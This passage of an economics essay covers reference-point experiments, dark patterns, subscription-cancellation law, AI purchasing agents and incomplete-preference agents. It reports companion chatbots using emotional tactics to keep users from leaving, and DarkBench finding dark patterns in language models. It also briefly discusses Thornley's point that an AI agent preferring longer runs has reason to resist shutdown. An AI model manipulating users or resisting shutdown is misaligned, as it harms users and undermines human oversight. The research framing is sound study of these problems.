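The experiments on effort gave mixed evidence that expectations set the reference point. Of the pricing methods described earlier, random sales, scarce bargains and a salesperson's questions about where the customer will wear the shoes all rely on the attachment effect, in which expecting to get a product makes people value it more. If expectations don't have this effect, these methods lose their theoretical basis. Free trials and automatic renewal would still work, because they rely on ownership and defaults.

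Researchers have mostly used mugs, pens and small sums of money to test whether expectations set the reference point. They vary how likely people are to end up with an item without changing what those people already have.

### The chance to swap

In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave 45 people a mug each. A coin toss in front of them determined whether they had a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to swap it for a pen. People with the 10% chance had good reason to expect to go home with the mug, and 77% of them chose to keep it, compared with 43% of those with the 90% chance. In a second experiment, a high chance of getting an item raised people's selling price for it by 20% to 30%.

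The first result is larger than we would expect from the theory. With η = 1 and λ = 3, people who follow their preferred plan will keep the mug if they value it at least half as much as the pen when the chance of a swap is 10%, and at least two thirds as much when the chance is 90%. Only people whose valuations fall between those limits should choose differently in the two conditions, so about a third of the participants would have to be in that narrow range to produce the result.

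The result also depended on people knowing that the odds had been set at random. In an earlier version with 63 people, Ericson and Fuster didn't reveal this, and the pattern reversed, with 38% keeping the mug when a swap was unlikely and 71% when it was likely. Heffetz explains that people who could rarely swap may have concluded that they had the worse item. Shoppers seldom know why a shop has limited an offer, so they may draw similar conclusions.

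Camerer and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 262 people. According to Heffetz, the effect was 69% of its original size, with a p-value of 0.055. This narrowly missed the replication project's cutoff of 0.05, so the experiment counted as one of the project's seven failed replications out of 18.

Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested expectations without ownership. A coin assigned each of 102 people a mug or a pen, and each person had either a 1% or a 99% chance of being able to choose their gift instead. A quiz confirmed that nearly all of them understood the odds. The coin changed the share choosing the mug by 8 percentage points among people who would almost certainly get the assigned item, and by 17 points among the others. If expectations mattered, the first effect should have been larger. A second experiment with 434 people found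 only small differences, often opposite to the prediction.

In two later experiments, the researchers told 342 people that the assigned item belonged to them. The coin again had less influence on those who expected to keep the item. The samples were large enough to rule out an effect of expectations as big as the 34 points that Ericson and Fuster found.

### Forcing people to trade

These results don't quite refute the theory. Someone who plans to keep a mug can carry out that plan whether the chance of a swap is 1% or 99%, so keeping it can be a personal equilibrium in both cases. Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014) therefore designed a stricter test in *Randomizing Endowments*, with 930 participants in Lausanne.

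In one experiment, some students received a mug and others 10 Swiss francs, and they stated the prices at which they would sell or buy the mug. They were also told the chance that everyone would have to trade at the market price, whatever prices they had stated. If that chance is 50%, an owner who wants to keep the mug and a buyer who wants to keep the money both have an even chance of ending up with the mug. If expectations set the reference point, both have the same one and should value the mug equally. Above 50%, buyers should value it more than owners do.

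The table gives results in francs for the first 465 students. The predictions use η = 1, λ = 1.5 and a mug worth 5.57 francs, values that match the first row.

| Chance of a forced trade | Sellers, predicted | Sellers, actual | Buyers, predicted | Buyers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.96 | 6.96 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| 25% | 6.22 | 7.06 | 4.98 | 3.65 |
| 50% | 5.57 | 6.40 | 5.57 | 3.73 |
| 75% | 4.98 | 7.07 | 6.22 | 4.08 |

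The gap between sellers and buyers should have closed and then reversed, but it stayed at between 2.50 and 3.40 francs.

Buyers did respond when the researchers explained the forced trades before showing anyone the mug. Their average offer rose from 3.24 francs at a 25% chance of a forced trade to 4.64 at 75%, about half the predicted change, while sellers' asking prices changed much less. In another version, a random draw set the price. Sellers with a 99% chance of losing the mug still asked for 6.21 francs, and buyers with a 99% chance of getting it offered 4.09.

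Goette, Harms and Sprenger suggest that projection bias could explain this, since people may not foresee how they would feel about the mug once they expected to own it. The published version, *Randomizing Endowments* (2019), is less negative than the 2014 paper. It reports "some tentative support" for the theory, but also that small changes in the design affected the results. The sellers' behaviour is still hard to reconcile with a reference point based only on expectations, and it suggests that lending customers a product creates attachment more reliably than telling them they will probably get it.

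### Do expectations need time to sink in?

Participants in these experiments typically read the odds on a page and make their choice a few minutes later. Heffetz suspected that they must get used to the odds, not just understand them. If so, the instructions could explain why Ericson and Fuster's results differed from Heffetz and List's. Ericson and Fuster read their instructions aloud and showed diagrams on a screen, while Heffetz and List used only printed text.

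He tested this by having people rehearse the odds. Each participant in Jerusalem received a water bottle or a chocolate bar, and a die roll would later determine whether their choice between the two counted. For some, the choice counted only if they rolled a four, and for others only if they didn't. Before choosing, they rolled the die 18 times and coloured a square blue for each four and red for anything else. A control group coloured squares for even and odd numbers, which had no bearing on their gift.

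The table combines data from the 480 people in these experiments and the 342 in the earlier ones. It shows how many percentage points the initial assignment added to the share of people who chose an item.

| | Choice would probably count | Assigned item would probably be final |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal, or irrelevant rehearsal | 21 | 7 |
| Relevant rehearsal | 2 | 20 |

Only the second row fits the theory. The difference between the two patterns has a p-value of 0.02, which is suggestive but not strong evidence, and the idea of sinking in doesn't explain why the first row goes the other way. Rehearsal also hadn't clearly helped in his effort experiments.

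If he is right, a shop can't create much attachment by announcing that a quarter of customers will get a bargain. Customers would have to experience the odds themselves, as people who visit the same supermarket every week do. A salesperson who spends half an hour helping someone plan a kitchen may also have more effect than an advertisement.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

The results may also be mixed because the experiments averaged together people who react in opposite ways. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) calls people gain-seeking if their λ is below 1, meaning that a gain pleases them more than an equal loss hurts.

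Suppose someone has a thermos and can either swap it for a picnic mat or try to keep it, with a 50% chance of having to swap anyway. Choosing to swap guarantees the mat, while trying to keep the thermos leaves the outcome uncertain. With η = 1 and λ = 1.5, a person who commits to a choice in advance will try to keep the thermos only if it is worth at least 1.67 times as much to them as the mat. With λ = 0.5, they will try to keep it if it is worth at least 0.6 times as much, because they enjoy the possible gain more than they fear the loss.

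To find out which type people were, Campos-Mercade and colleagues asked 500 students in San Diego how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. With η = 1, that uncertain rate motivates a worker as much as a fixed rate of

20 − 5(λ − 1) cents.

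This is 16.75 cents for someone with λ = 1.65, the average in the experiment, and 22.5 cents for someone with λ = 0.5. Of the 453 students with usable answers, 71% were classified as loss-averse and 29% as gain-seeking. But only 39% were clearly loss-averse and 11% clearly gain-seeking, while the other half could have been either.

The students then chose how much to work for an even chance of being paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise, they would get $20 or nothing, regardless of their work. The $20 was much more likely than nothing in one condition and much less likely in the other. The theory implies that a person with λ = 1.65 would value another row at 12.6 cents in the first condition and 7.4 cents in the second. For a person with λ = 0.5, the values are 8 and 12 cents.

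On average, students chose to do about 26% more when the $20 was likely, and the increase was larger for those with a higher λ. This supports the theory better than most earlier work on effort. But gain-seeking students also did slightly more on average, although the theory predicts they would do less. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that something other than expectations probably affected effort too.

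### The exchange experiment

Their other experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, used forced trades. Participants first received one of two objects and said how much they liked and wanted each, and which they would rather keep. The researchers treated an unusually strong preference for the object received as a sign of loss aversion. They classified 76% of people as loss-averse and 24% as gain-seeking, and the median λ was 1.34.

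Each person then received one of two different objects and could offer to swap it. Some faced no forced trades and others a 50% chance of one. About 38% offered to swap in both conditions, so the average effect was zero. The lines that Campos-Mercade and colleagues fitted to the data show what the average conceals:

| λ | Offer to swap, no forced trades | Offer to swap, 50% chance of a forced trade | Change in percentage points |
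|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 28% | −23 |
| 1 | 44% | 32% | −12 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| 2.5 | 23% | 44% | +21 |

People's tastes for particular objects probably did not produce this pattern, because the second pair of objects was unrelated to the first. But nearly two thirds of the difference between types comes from the column without forced trades, which shows only that people who favoured the first object they received also tended to keep the second. The next column rises slightly with λ, which is the best evidence here that expectations matter. It would be flat if forced trades had merely weakened people's attachment to the objects they received.

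The theory also predicts no change at λ = 1, but the fitted lines cross at about 1.5. More than half of the participants were below 1.5, so many mildly loss-averse people seem to have reacted in the opposite direction to the prediction.

The share of gain-seeking people is also uncertain. In a 2020 version of the paper, Goette and colleagues used different assumptions and put it at 38% for the same participants. They calculated that the theory implied an average effect of only 5.9 percentage points, which would take about 2,250 people to detect reliably. An effect this small helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. It also means that a shop that treats all its customers alike should see little effect from changing their expectations.

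### Could a seller find the right customers?

Most of the examples so far have used λ = 3, which is about twice the average in these experiments. Take the $20 lamp again, with η = 1 and money lost and gained counting equally. A customer who feels sure of getting the lamp will pay up to

10 × (1 + λ) dollars.

The limit is $40 at λ = 3, $25 at λ = 1.5, and $15 at λ = 0.5. The customer with λ = 0.5 is gain-seeking and would have paid $20 if the salesperson had said nothing. Once they expect the lamp, getting it is no longer a gain, and going without it doesn't hurt them much. The seller has lost a sale, and the customer is no worse off than if they had never entered the shop.

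Suppose a seller creates this expectation in everyone and charges a single price. If customers resembled the students in the effort experiment, half would buy at $26.60. Revenue would average $13.30 per customer, less than the $20 from an ordinary price that everyone accepts. The method could still be more profitable if the lamp were expensive to make, because the seller would make only half as many. If each lamp cost $15 to make, the profit per customer would be $5.80 instead of $5.

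A seller who could pick out the most loss-averse customers would do better, but data on how people gamble or invest may not help predict how they would react to a sales pitch. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also used lotteries to measure their San Diego students' attitudes to losses. The results barely correlated with those from the work decisions (0.09) and didn't predict who would respond to the change in expectations.

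Questions about similar products look more promising, since three simple ones were enough to separate the groups in Bonn. Even there, a person's estimated λ and the chance of a forced trade together explained only 2% of the variation in who offered to swap. A large online shop wouldn't need to estimate λ, because it could try the method several times on each customer and keep using it only on those it worked on.

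Students may also be a poor guide to customers in general. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite Chapman and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 59% of the general population is gain-seeking. A seller could profit from such people by offering them uncertainty instead. With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, someone who commits in advance would pay up to $62.50 for a 50% chance of winning $100.

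## Dark patterns, sludge and the laws against them, 2010 to 2026

To profit from customers' expectations, a seller has to find those who weigh losses heavily. Designing the screens on which people order and cancel lets a seller influence many more customers, because most such designs rely on defaults, effort and inattention. In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull began collecting examples of these designs on a website and called them dark patterns. The term now covers interface designs that benefit their owner by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. *Dark patterns in online shopping* traces the largest body of research on the subject to Brignull's work.

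Sludge is friction that keeps people from doing what they want. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who together wrote *Nudge* (2008), helped popularise the word. Thaler encountered sludge when a London newspaper put its review of his memoir behind a paywall. He could read the review by taking a one-month trial for £1, but the trial would turn into a full-price subscription, and cancelling required about two weeks' notice and a phone call to London during office hours. A needlessly long form for a government benefit is also sludge, even if no one intended the friction or profits from it.

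### What the designs change

| Design | What it sets | What the customer must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-ticked box that adds insurance | The default | Notice the box and untick it |
| A free trial with the renewal term in small print | The default | Find the term and remember the date |
| A cancellation process spread over several pages | The cost of leaving the default | Keep going to the end |
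| A screen warning "you will lose your benefits" | The reference point | Compare the benefits with the price |

Only the last design depends on loss aversion. Suppose a membership costs $15 a month and gives a customer $10 worth of use, with η = 1 and λ = 3. A customer who has decided to leave and already thinks of the membership as over gets a utility of 0 from cancelling and −40 from staying. If the warning makes them think like a member again, cancelling gives −15, because giving up the benefits now counts as a loss, and staying gives −5. They therefore stay and keep paying $5 a month more than the membership is worth to them.

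The experiments with mugs and forced trades give some reason to doubt that one screen can move a reference point so quickly. But the warning usually appears partway through a long cancellation process, where it also adds a page to read and another chance to give up.

### How common they are

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used a program to search about 11,000 English-language shopping sites by opening product pages, adding items to the basket and going as far as the checkout. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11.1% of the sites searched, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022).

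Most of these had little to do with defaults. They included 632 messages about low stock and 393 countdown timers, which are meant to make shoppers expect that an offer will soon disappear. Only 52 set a default or made it hard to leave one: seven items slipped into the basket, 14 hidden subscriptions and 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The count of 52 is low partly because the program analysed text, so it missed designs that rely on colour or layout, and never bought anything, so it couldn't try to cancel a subscription. The 11.1%, now seven years old, is therefore a minimum.

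### How well they work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested dark patterns on a representative sample of Americans. Participants answered a decoy survey about privacy, as Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains. A message then told them that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. They believed their own money was at stake, though nobody was charged.

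The control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to decline had to choose "other options", state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about the dangers of identity theft, which people could not leave for ten seconds, and a confusingly worded final question.

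Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator:

| Design | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because some people closed the survey rather than click through the aggressive version's repeated screens. If everyone who accepted the plain offer would also have accepted the others, the design caused 14 of every 25 acceptances in the mild version and 26 of every 37 in the aggressive one. The control group was also told they were already enrolled, so these differences mostly measure the effect of adding extra steps and wording to a default, not the effect of the default itself.

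Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. The mild version caused no backlash, while the aggressive one made many participants angry. A company that cares about its reputation would therefore probably prefer the mild design, which gets more than twice as many sign-ups as a plain offer. Acceptance did not differ significantly between participants shown a price of $2.99 a month and those shown $8.99. If real customers behave the same way, a seller using these designs can triple the price and lose very few customers.

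A second experiment tested each design separately. Hiding important terms, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded language worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act at once did not increase sales. The countdown timers and similar messages that were common in the 2019 crawl may therefore be among the less harmful designs.

A field experiment on cookie banners, which ask permission to track visitors to a website, supports the finding about obstruction. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the banners they saw while browsing as usual. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance the most, while changes to the banner's appearance had smaller effects. Accepting cookies has no visible price,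 so people may put up with less trouble to refuse them than they would to avoid a monthly bill.

### Chatbots that hold on to their users

A chatbot can make it harder for a user to leave by how it responds to a goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner. In roughly two out of five, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some tactics made them more likely to say they would stop using the app.

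*DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose language models with 660 prompts designed to bring out behaviour such as favouring the developer's products or encouraging the user to treat the model as a friend. It found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations on average. Its definition of a dark pattern includes flattery and harmful content, and the models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would steer a purchase.

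### The American rule that never took effect

A negative option is a contract in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to a charge (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule for nearly all such contracts. Sellers would have had to state the terms clearly, get consent to the renewal, and make cancelling as easy as signing up. The agency dropped proposals to require yearly reminders and to bar sellers from making new offers to departing customers without asking first.

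A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule requiring easy cancellation in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply. Bode, writing on the technology site Techdirt, blames a political campaign to weaken regulators. The court's stated reason was that the FTC had skipped a required procedural step, publishing a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The judges did not decide whether easy cancellation was a good idea. The FTC took the first steps towards a new rule in early 2026.

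The ruling left in place the 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a negative option before taking billing details, obtain the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A requirement that cancellation be "simple" is more open to interpretation than a requirement that it be "as easy as signing up".

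### Amazon Prime

In its largest case of this kind, the FTC sued Amazon under ROSCA in 2023 over Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery and streaming video. It alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their informed consent, partly through checkout pages where the button to join was much easier to find than the way to decline.

According to the FTC, customers could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling took at least six, over four pages that offered 15 options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. One page asked members to look back at the services they had used, and others offered them cheaper plans, so the process combined sludge with an appeal to what members would be giving up. Amazon simplified it shortly before the FTC sued.

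In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial that followed, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancellation easy. It may no longer label that button with a phrase such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which presents declining Prime as a loss.

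The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unintentionally or had trouble cancelling. The $2.5 billion settlement comes to about $71 each, a little under five months of Prime at $14.99. A late canceller with the same inertia as the newspaper readers would pay about that much in a year. If Prime members were similar, the settlement roughly equalled Amazon's gain and would do little to deter another company, especially one that expected not to be caught. Amazon's actual gain is not public, however, and many members stayed longer or paid less.

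### States and cities

State laws now fill some of the gap left by the FTC's rule. Williams (2026) describes widespread support for them in *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*. Since July 2025, California has required companies to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up. A company can still offer a departing customer a discount or explain what they will lose, but online it must show a prominent "click to cancel" button beside the message, so the customer can cancel without reading it. New York City adopted its own cancellation rules in July 2026.

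Companies that sell nationally may find it cheaper to give everyone the same cancellation page than to check where each customer lives. If so, California's rule will protect people in states that have no such law.

### The European Union and the UK

An EU directive that has applied since 2014 requires sellers to get the customer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. If a seller instead uses a pre-ticked box or another default that the customer has to reject, the customer can get the money back. The shopper with a drawer full of bulbs, who left the box for a $3 bulb ticked, could reclaim the $3. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract where the customer has a legal right to do so. That right usually lasts 14 days, so the button doesn't help someone who forgets a subscription for six months.

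Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban leaves a large gap because it covers only platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, not a newspaper selling its own subscriptions, and excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was partly for a breach of Article 25, but that breach concerned misleading verification badges, not a default.

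On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to close this gap. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would apply a ban like the one in Article 25 to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Ten designs would be illegal in all circumstances, and the Commission could add others without a new law. The ten include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentions free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much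 of the EU.

The proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force.

The Commission was less strict about features that keep people online, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring them to turn these features off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises that choice on behalf of a digital-rights group. Research on defaults supports her criticism, since many people keep whatever setting they start with and an off switch will mainly help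 those who already want to use it.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 takes a different approach to forgotten subscriptions. It will require sellers to remind customers before a free trial ends and regularly afterwards, to make cancelling easy, and to give customers another 14 days to cancel after a trial or a yearly renewal. The reminders address inattention, since an easier cancellation page doesn't help customers who never open it. The government planned to start the rules in spring 2026 but postponed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

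### When an AI agent makes the purchase

Legislators wrote most of these rules for a person looking at a screen. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the AI agents acting for them. EU law also requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge a duty to pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them.

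Under US federal law, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. This may hurt the user, because a subscription can be binding without proof that anyone understood the terms.

| Law | Main requirement | Status | Purchase by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: ROSCA | Clear terms, informed consent, simple way to stop charges | In force | Not mentioned; unclear whose understanding counts |
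| US: FTC cancellation rule | Cancelling as easy as joining | Struck down in 2025 | No effect |
| California's renewal law | Online cancellation, with a button beside any last offer | In force | Not mentioned |
| EU: ban on pre-ticked extras | Refund of payments obtained through a default | In force | Probably covered |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No manipulative design on online platforms | In force | Unclear if only the agent saw the design |
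| EU: Digital Fairness Act | Ban for all traders, with ten designs always illegal | Proposed | Has rules on agents; their strength is uncertain |
| UK: 2024 Act | Reminders, easy exit, cooling-off periods | Start postponed | Not mentioned |

The ban on pre-ticked extras should be the easiest to apply, because a court can check whether the box was ticked without asking who saw it. A rule against misleading the consumer is harder to apply if the consumer never saw the page. The proposed Digital Fairness Act addresses agents that act for people, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, treat whether the Act would protect those agents' users well as an open question. Easy cancellation rules may be worth more to people who have agents, since an agent can check subscriptions every month, a task people tire of.

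### Where does persuasion end?

Critics of these laws can fairly say that the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear. Leszczyńska's *Public Perception and Unfair Trade Practices in the Digital Era* uses Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of dark patterns, which includes interfaces that "manipulate users into taking certain actions". That leaves open what counts as manipulation. For example, a warning that a member will lose free delivery may be true and useful.

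Experiments can clarify the line between persuasion and manipulation by comparing a design with a plain version. If a design more than doubles the number of people who accept, most of those acceptances would not have happened without it. Companies often have this data because they test different versions of a page on their customers. But someone has to decide what the plain version looks like. A true statement that a product is excellent might also double its sales. The test works better for obstacles and hidden terms, which give customers no reason to want the product. Lists of banned designs avoid these problems for the designs they name, but companies can look for others.

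### Would easy cancellation raise prices?

Easy cancellation could make a service more expensive for the people who want it. Suppose a service costs $7,500 a month to run, however many people use it, and 1,000 subscribers pay $7.50 each. A quarter of them want to leave but haven't got through the cancellation process. If they leave, the company must charge the other 750 people $10 each, a third more, to cover its costs. The remaining customers pay $1,875 more in total, which is what the others save, because people who didn't want the service no longer subsidise those who do. If less educated customers are more often caught, as with the mild design, the old price was low partly at their expense.

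Prices need not rise, though. A company with little competition may have kept its price high because trapped customers don't react to it, and might cut the price once they can leave. An easier exit can also attract customers who would otherwise stay away, as many of the newspaper's readers did when the trial renewed automatically. Automatic renewal earned that newspaper little extra, so losing it would have given the newspaper little reason to raise prices. The services in the payment-card study had more to lose, since much of their revenue came from customers' inattention.

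The cost of complying is probably a smaller concern. The $100 million threshold that led to the FTC's rule being struck down is about 30 cents a year for each American, though the rule could have cost more than that. The European Commission estimates that its proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. But that estimate includes the value of lost time and covers much more than subscriptions, and the Commission wants the law passed.

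## AI agents that keep the status quo unless a trade is clearly better, 1986 to 2026

Laws against dark patterns restrict what sellers can show buyers. Developers can also choose how an AI agent responds to what sellers show it. One cautious rule is to keep the current option unless a new one is clearly better, which makes status quo bias a deliberate policy.

The rule matters most when an agent has incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose an AI agent books holidays for a couple and ranks one option above another only if both partners do. One loves the sea and the other loves the mountains, so the agent can't rank a seaside hotel against a mountain cabin. This differs from a tie. If the two were equally good, taking $20 off the price of the cabin would make the agent prefer it. Here the discount leaves them unranked, because the partner who loves the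 sea would still rather pay $20 more for the hotel.

### Bewley's inertia rule

The economist Truman Bewley set out the rule in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002. His agents have incomplete preferences because they don't know the probabilities they face. They prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every set of probabilities they consider possible.

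A ticket pays $100 if it rains next Sunday. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60% will buy the ticket for less than $40 and sell it for more than $60. At any price in between, they keep what they have. The lamp's owner and buyer behaved similarly at prices between $10 and $40, but Bewley's explanation doesn't require loss aversion.

Under the inertia rule, an agent leaves the status quo only for an option it strictly prefers. Bewley argued that the rule is consistent with rationality, but not that rationality requires it. Someone who can't rank two options could just as reasonably pick either.

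Economists later used incomplete preferences to explain status quo bias in people. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objected to theories in which a person's preferences change with what they own. Such theories treat the same person with and without a mug as two different agents, so nobody can say whether a trade made them better off. If the person's preferences are incomplete but fixed, an observer can judge a trade by those preferences, which is necessary to distinguish steering from exploitation.

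In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues that the endowment effect follows from rationality, since people can avoid harm by keeping the status quo until they get an unambiguously better offer. *Choices without preferences* (2025) separates working out what one prefers from acting on it, and attributes the endowment effect to caution in the second step. But inertia can't explain the results of Kahneman and colleagues' job problem, because people in it couldn't keep the training post.

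### The money pump it blocks

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a dean who profits from someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Agents whose preferences are incomplete but not cyclic can also be money-pumped.

Let A be the couple's seaside hotel at the price they booked, A− the same hotel for $20 more, and B the cabin. Both partners prefer A to A−, but the agent can't rank A or A− against B. If it trades freely between unranked options, a travel site can move it from A to B and then from B to A−, leaving the couple to pay $20 more for the same hotel. An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses the first trade, so the couple keep their original booking.

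The same refusal can also make the agent miss a bargain. Suppose the site gives $20 off the hotel to customers who currently have a cabin booked, and call the discounted hotel A+. An agent that had accepted B could then have moved to A+, which both partners prefer to A. The inertia rule leaves them with A.

### Whoever orders the offers picks the outcome

Each partner has a score for each holiday. Their current booking scores (1, 1), and the agent accepts only offers that raise both scores. The site can offer a surfing hotel that scores (5, 1.1) or a lakeside house that scores (3, 3).

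| Current booking | First offer | Second offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 1.1), accepted | (3, 3), refused | (5, 1.1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3), accepted | (5, 1.1), refused | (3, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (5, 1.1), refused | (3, 3), accepted | (3, 3) |

A site that earns more commission on the surfing hotel has an incentive to offer it first. This steers the agent but doesn't exploit it, because the agent can't rank the two results. The second partner may still consider it exploitation, because they could have had a score of 3 instead of 1.1.

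The site cannot leave the agent with something worse than an offer it turned down just by reordering direct offers. Every trade the agent accepts is an improvement, so its final booking is at least as good as the one it had when it refused an earlier offer. If the refused offer were better than the final booking, it would also have been better than the booking at the time, and the agent would have taken it. To exploit the agent, the site needs something more, such as a discount that it gives only to people who have first accepted an unranked option.

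The site can also lower the starting point. With a booking of (2, 2), the agent would refuse the surfing hotel, but it accepts once the site has downgraded the booking to (1, 1). It would then even accept (1.5, 1.5), although both partners preferred their original holiday. Coles did something similar when it raised a price and then advertised a reduction smaller than the increase. If the couple had a right to keep the original booking, the site has exploited them. An agent that remembered that booking could have insisted on it.

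An agent can also wait and compare all the offers together. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) and *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) extend the standard model of choice to people with a status quo. In the 2013 model, the person first rules out every option that isn't appealing from the perspective of the status quo, then chooses the remaining option with the highest utility. Under a stronger assumption about the person's bias, the first step becomes a comparison on several criteria, like the couple's two scores.

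If the couple's agent uses the total score for the second step, it chooses the surfing hotel, by 6.1 to 6. If it uses the lower of the two scores, it chooses the lakeside house. Either way, the order of the offers no longer matters, but the starting point still does, because from (2, 2) the surfing hotel fails the first step whatever its total.

### A committee that trades its vetoes

AI researchers became interested in such agents because of a common argument that a capable agent must either maximise a single utility function or leave itself open to exploitation. Wentworth (2019) gave a counterexample in *Why Subagents?*: an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and won't swap it for the other. The agent never pays for a series of trades that returns it to its original pizza, yet no utility function over toppings describes its behaviour.

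Wentworth showed that a committee can represent any such agent that has a finite number of options and no cycles in its preferences. Each member maximises their own utility, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. He gave financial markets as a real example, since traders don't spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley then proposed a use for incomplete preferences, which he later described in *The shutdown problem* (2024). An AI agent that prefers a longer run to a shorter one has a reason to stop people from switching it off. One that prefers a shorter run has a reason to get itself switched off, which makes it useless. Thornley suggested training agents to leave runs of different lengths unranked, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other.

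By then Wentworth had changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argued that a committee would do better by trading away some of its vetoes. In its example, David and John share a pizza and change it only if both agree. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's, in the same order, are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni.

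Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. While they keep their vetoes, they never switch. If they sign a contract giving up their vetoes, they end with anchovy when they start with mushroom, and with pepperoni when they start with anchovy. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they used to have mushroom, so both gain.

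| Chance of starting with mushroom / anchovy | Contract | Final chance of mushroom / anchovy / pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | None | 50% / 50% / 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 50% / 50% | Both give up their vetoes | 0% / 50% / 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 25% / 75% | None | 25% / 75% / 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 25% / 75% | Both give up their vetoes | 0% / 25% / 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
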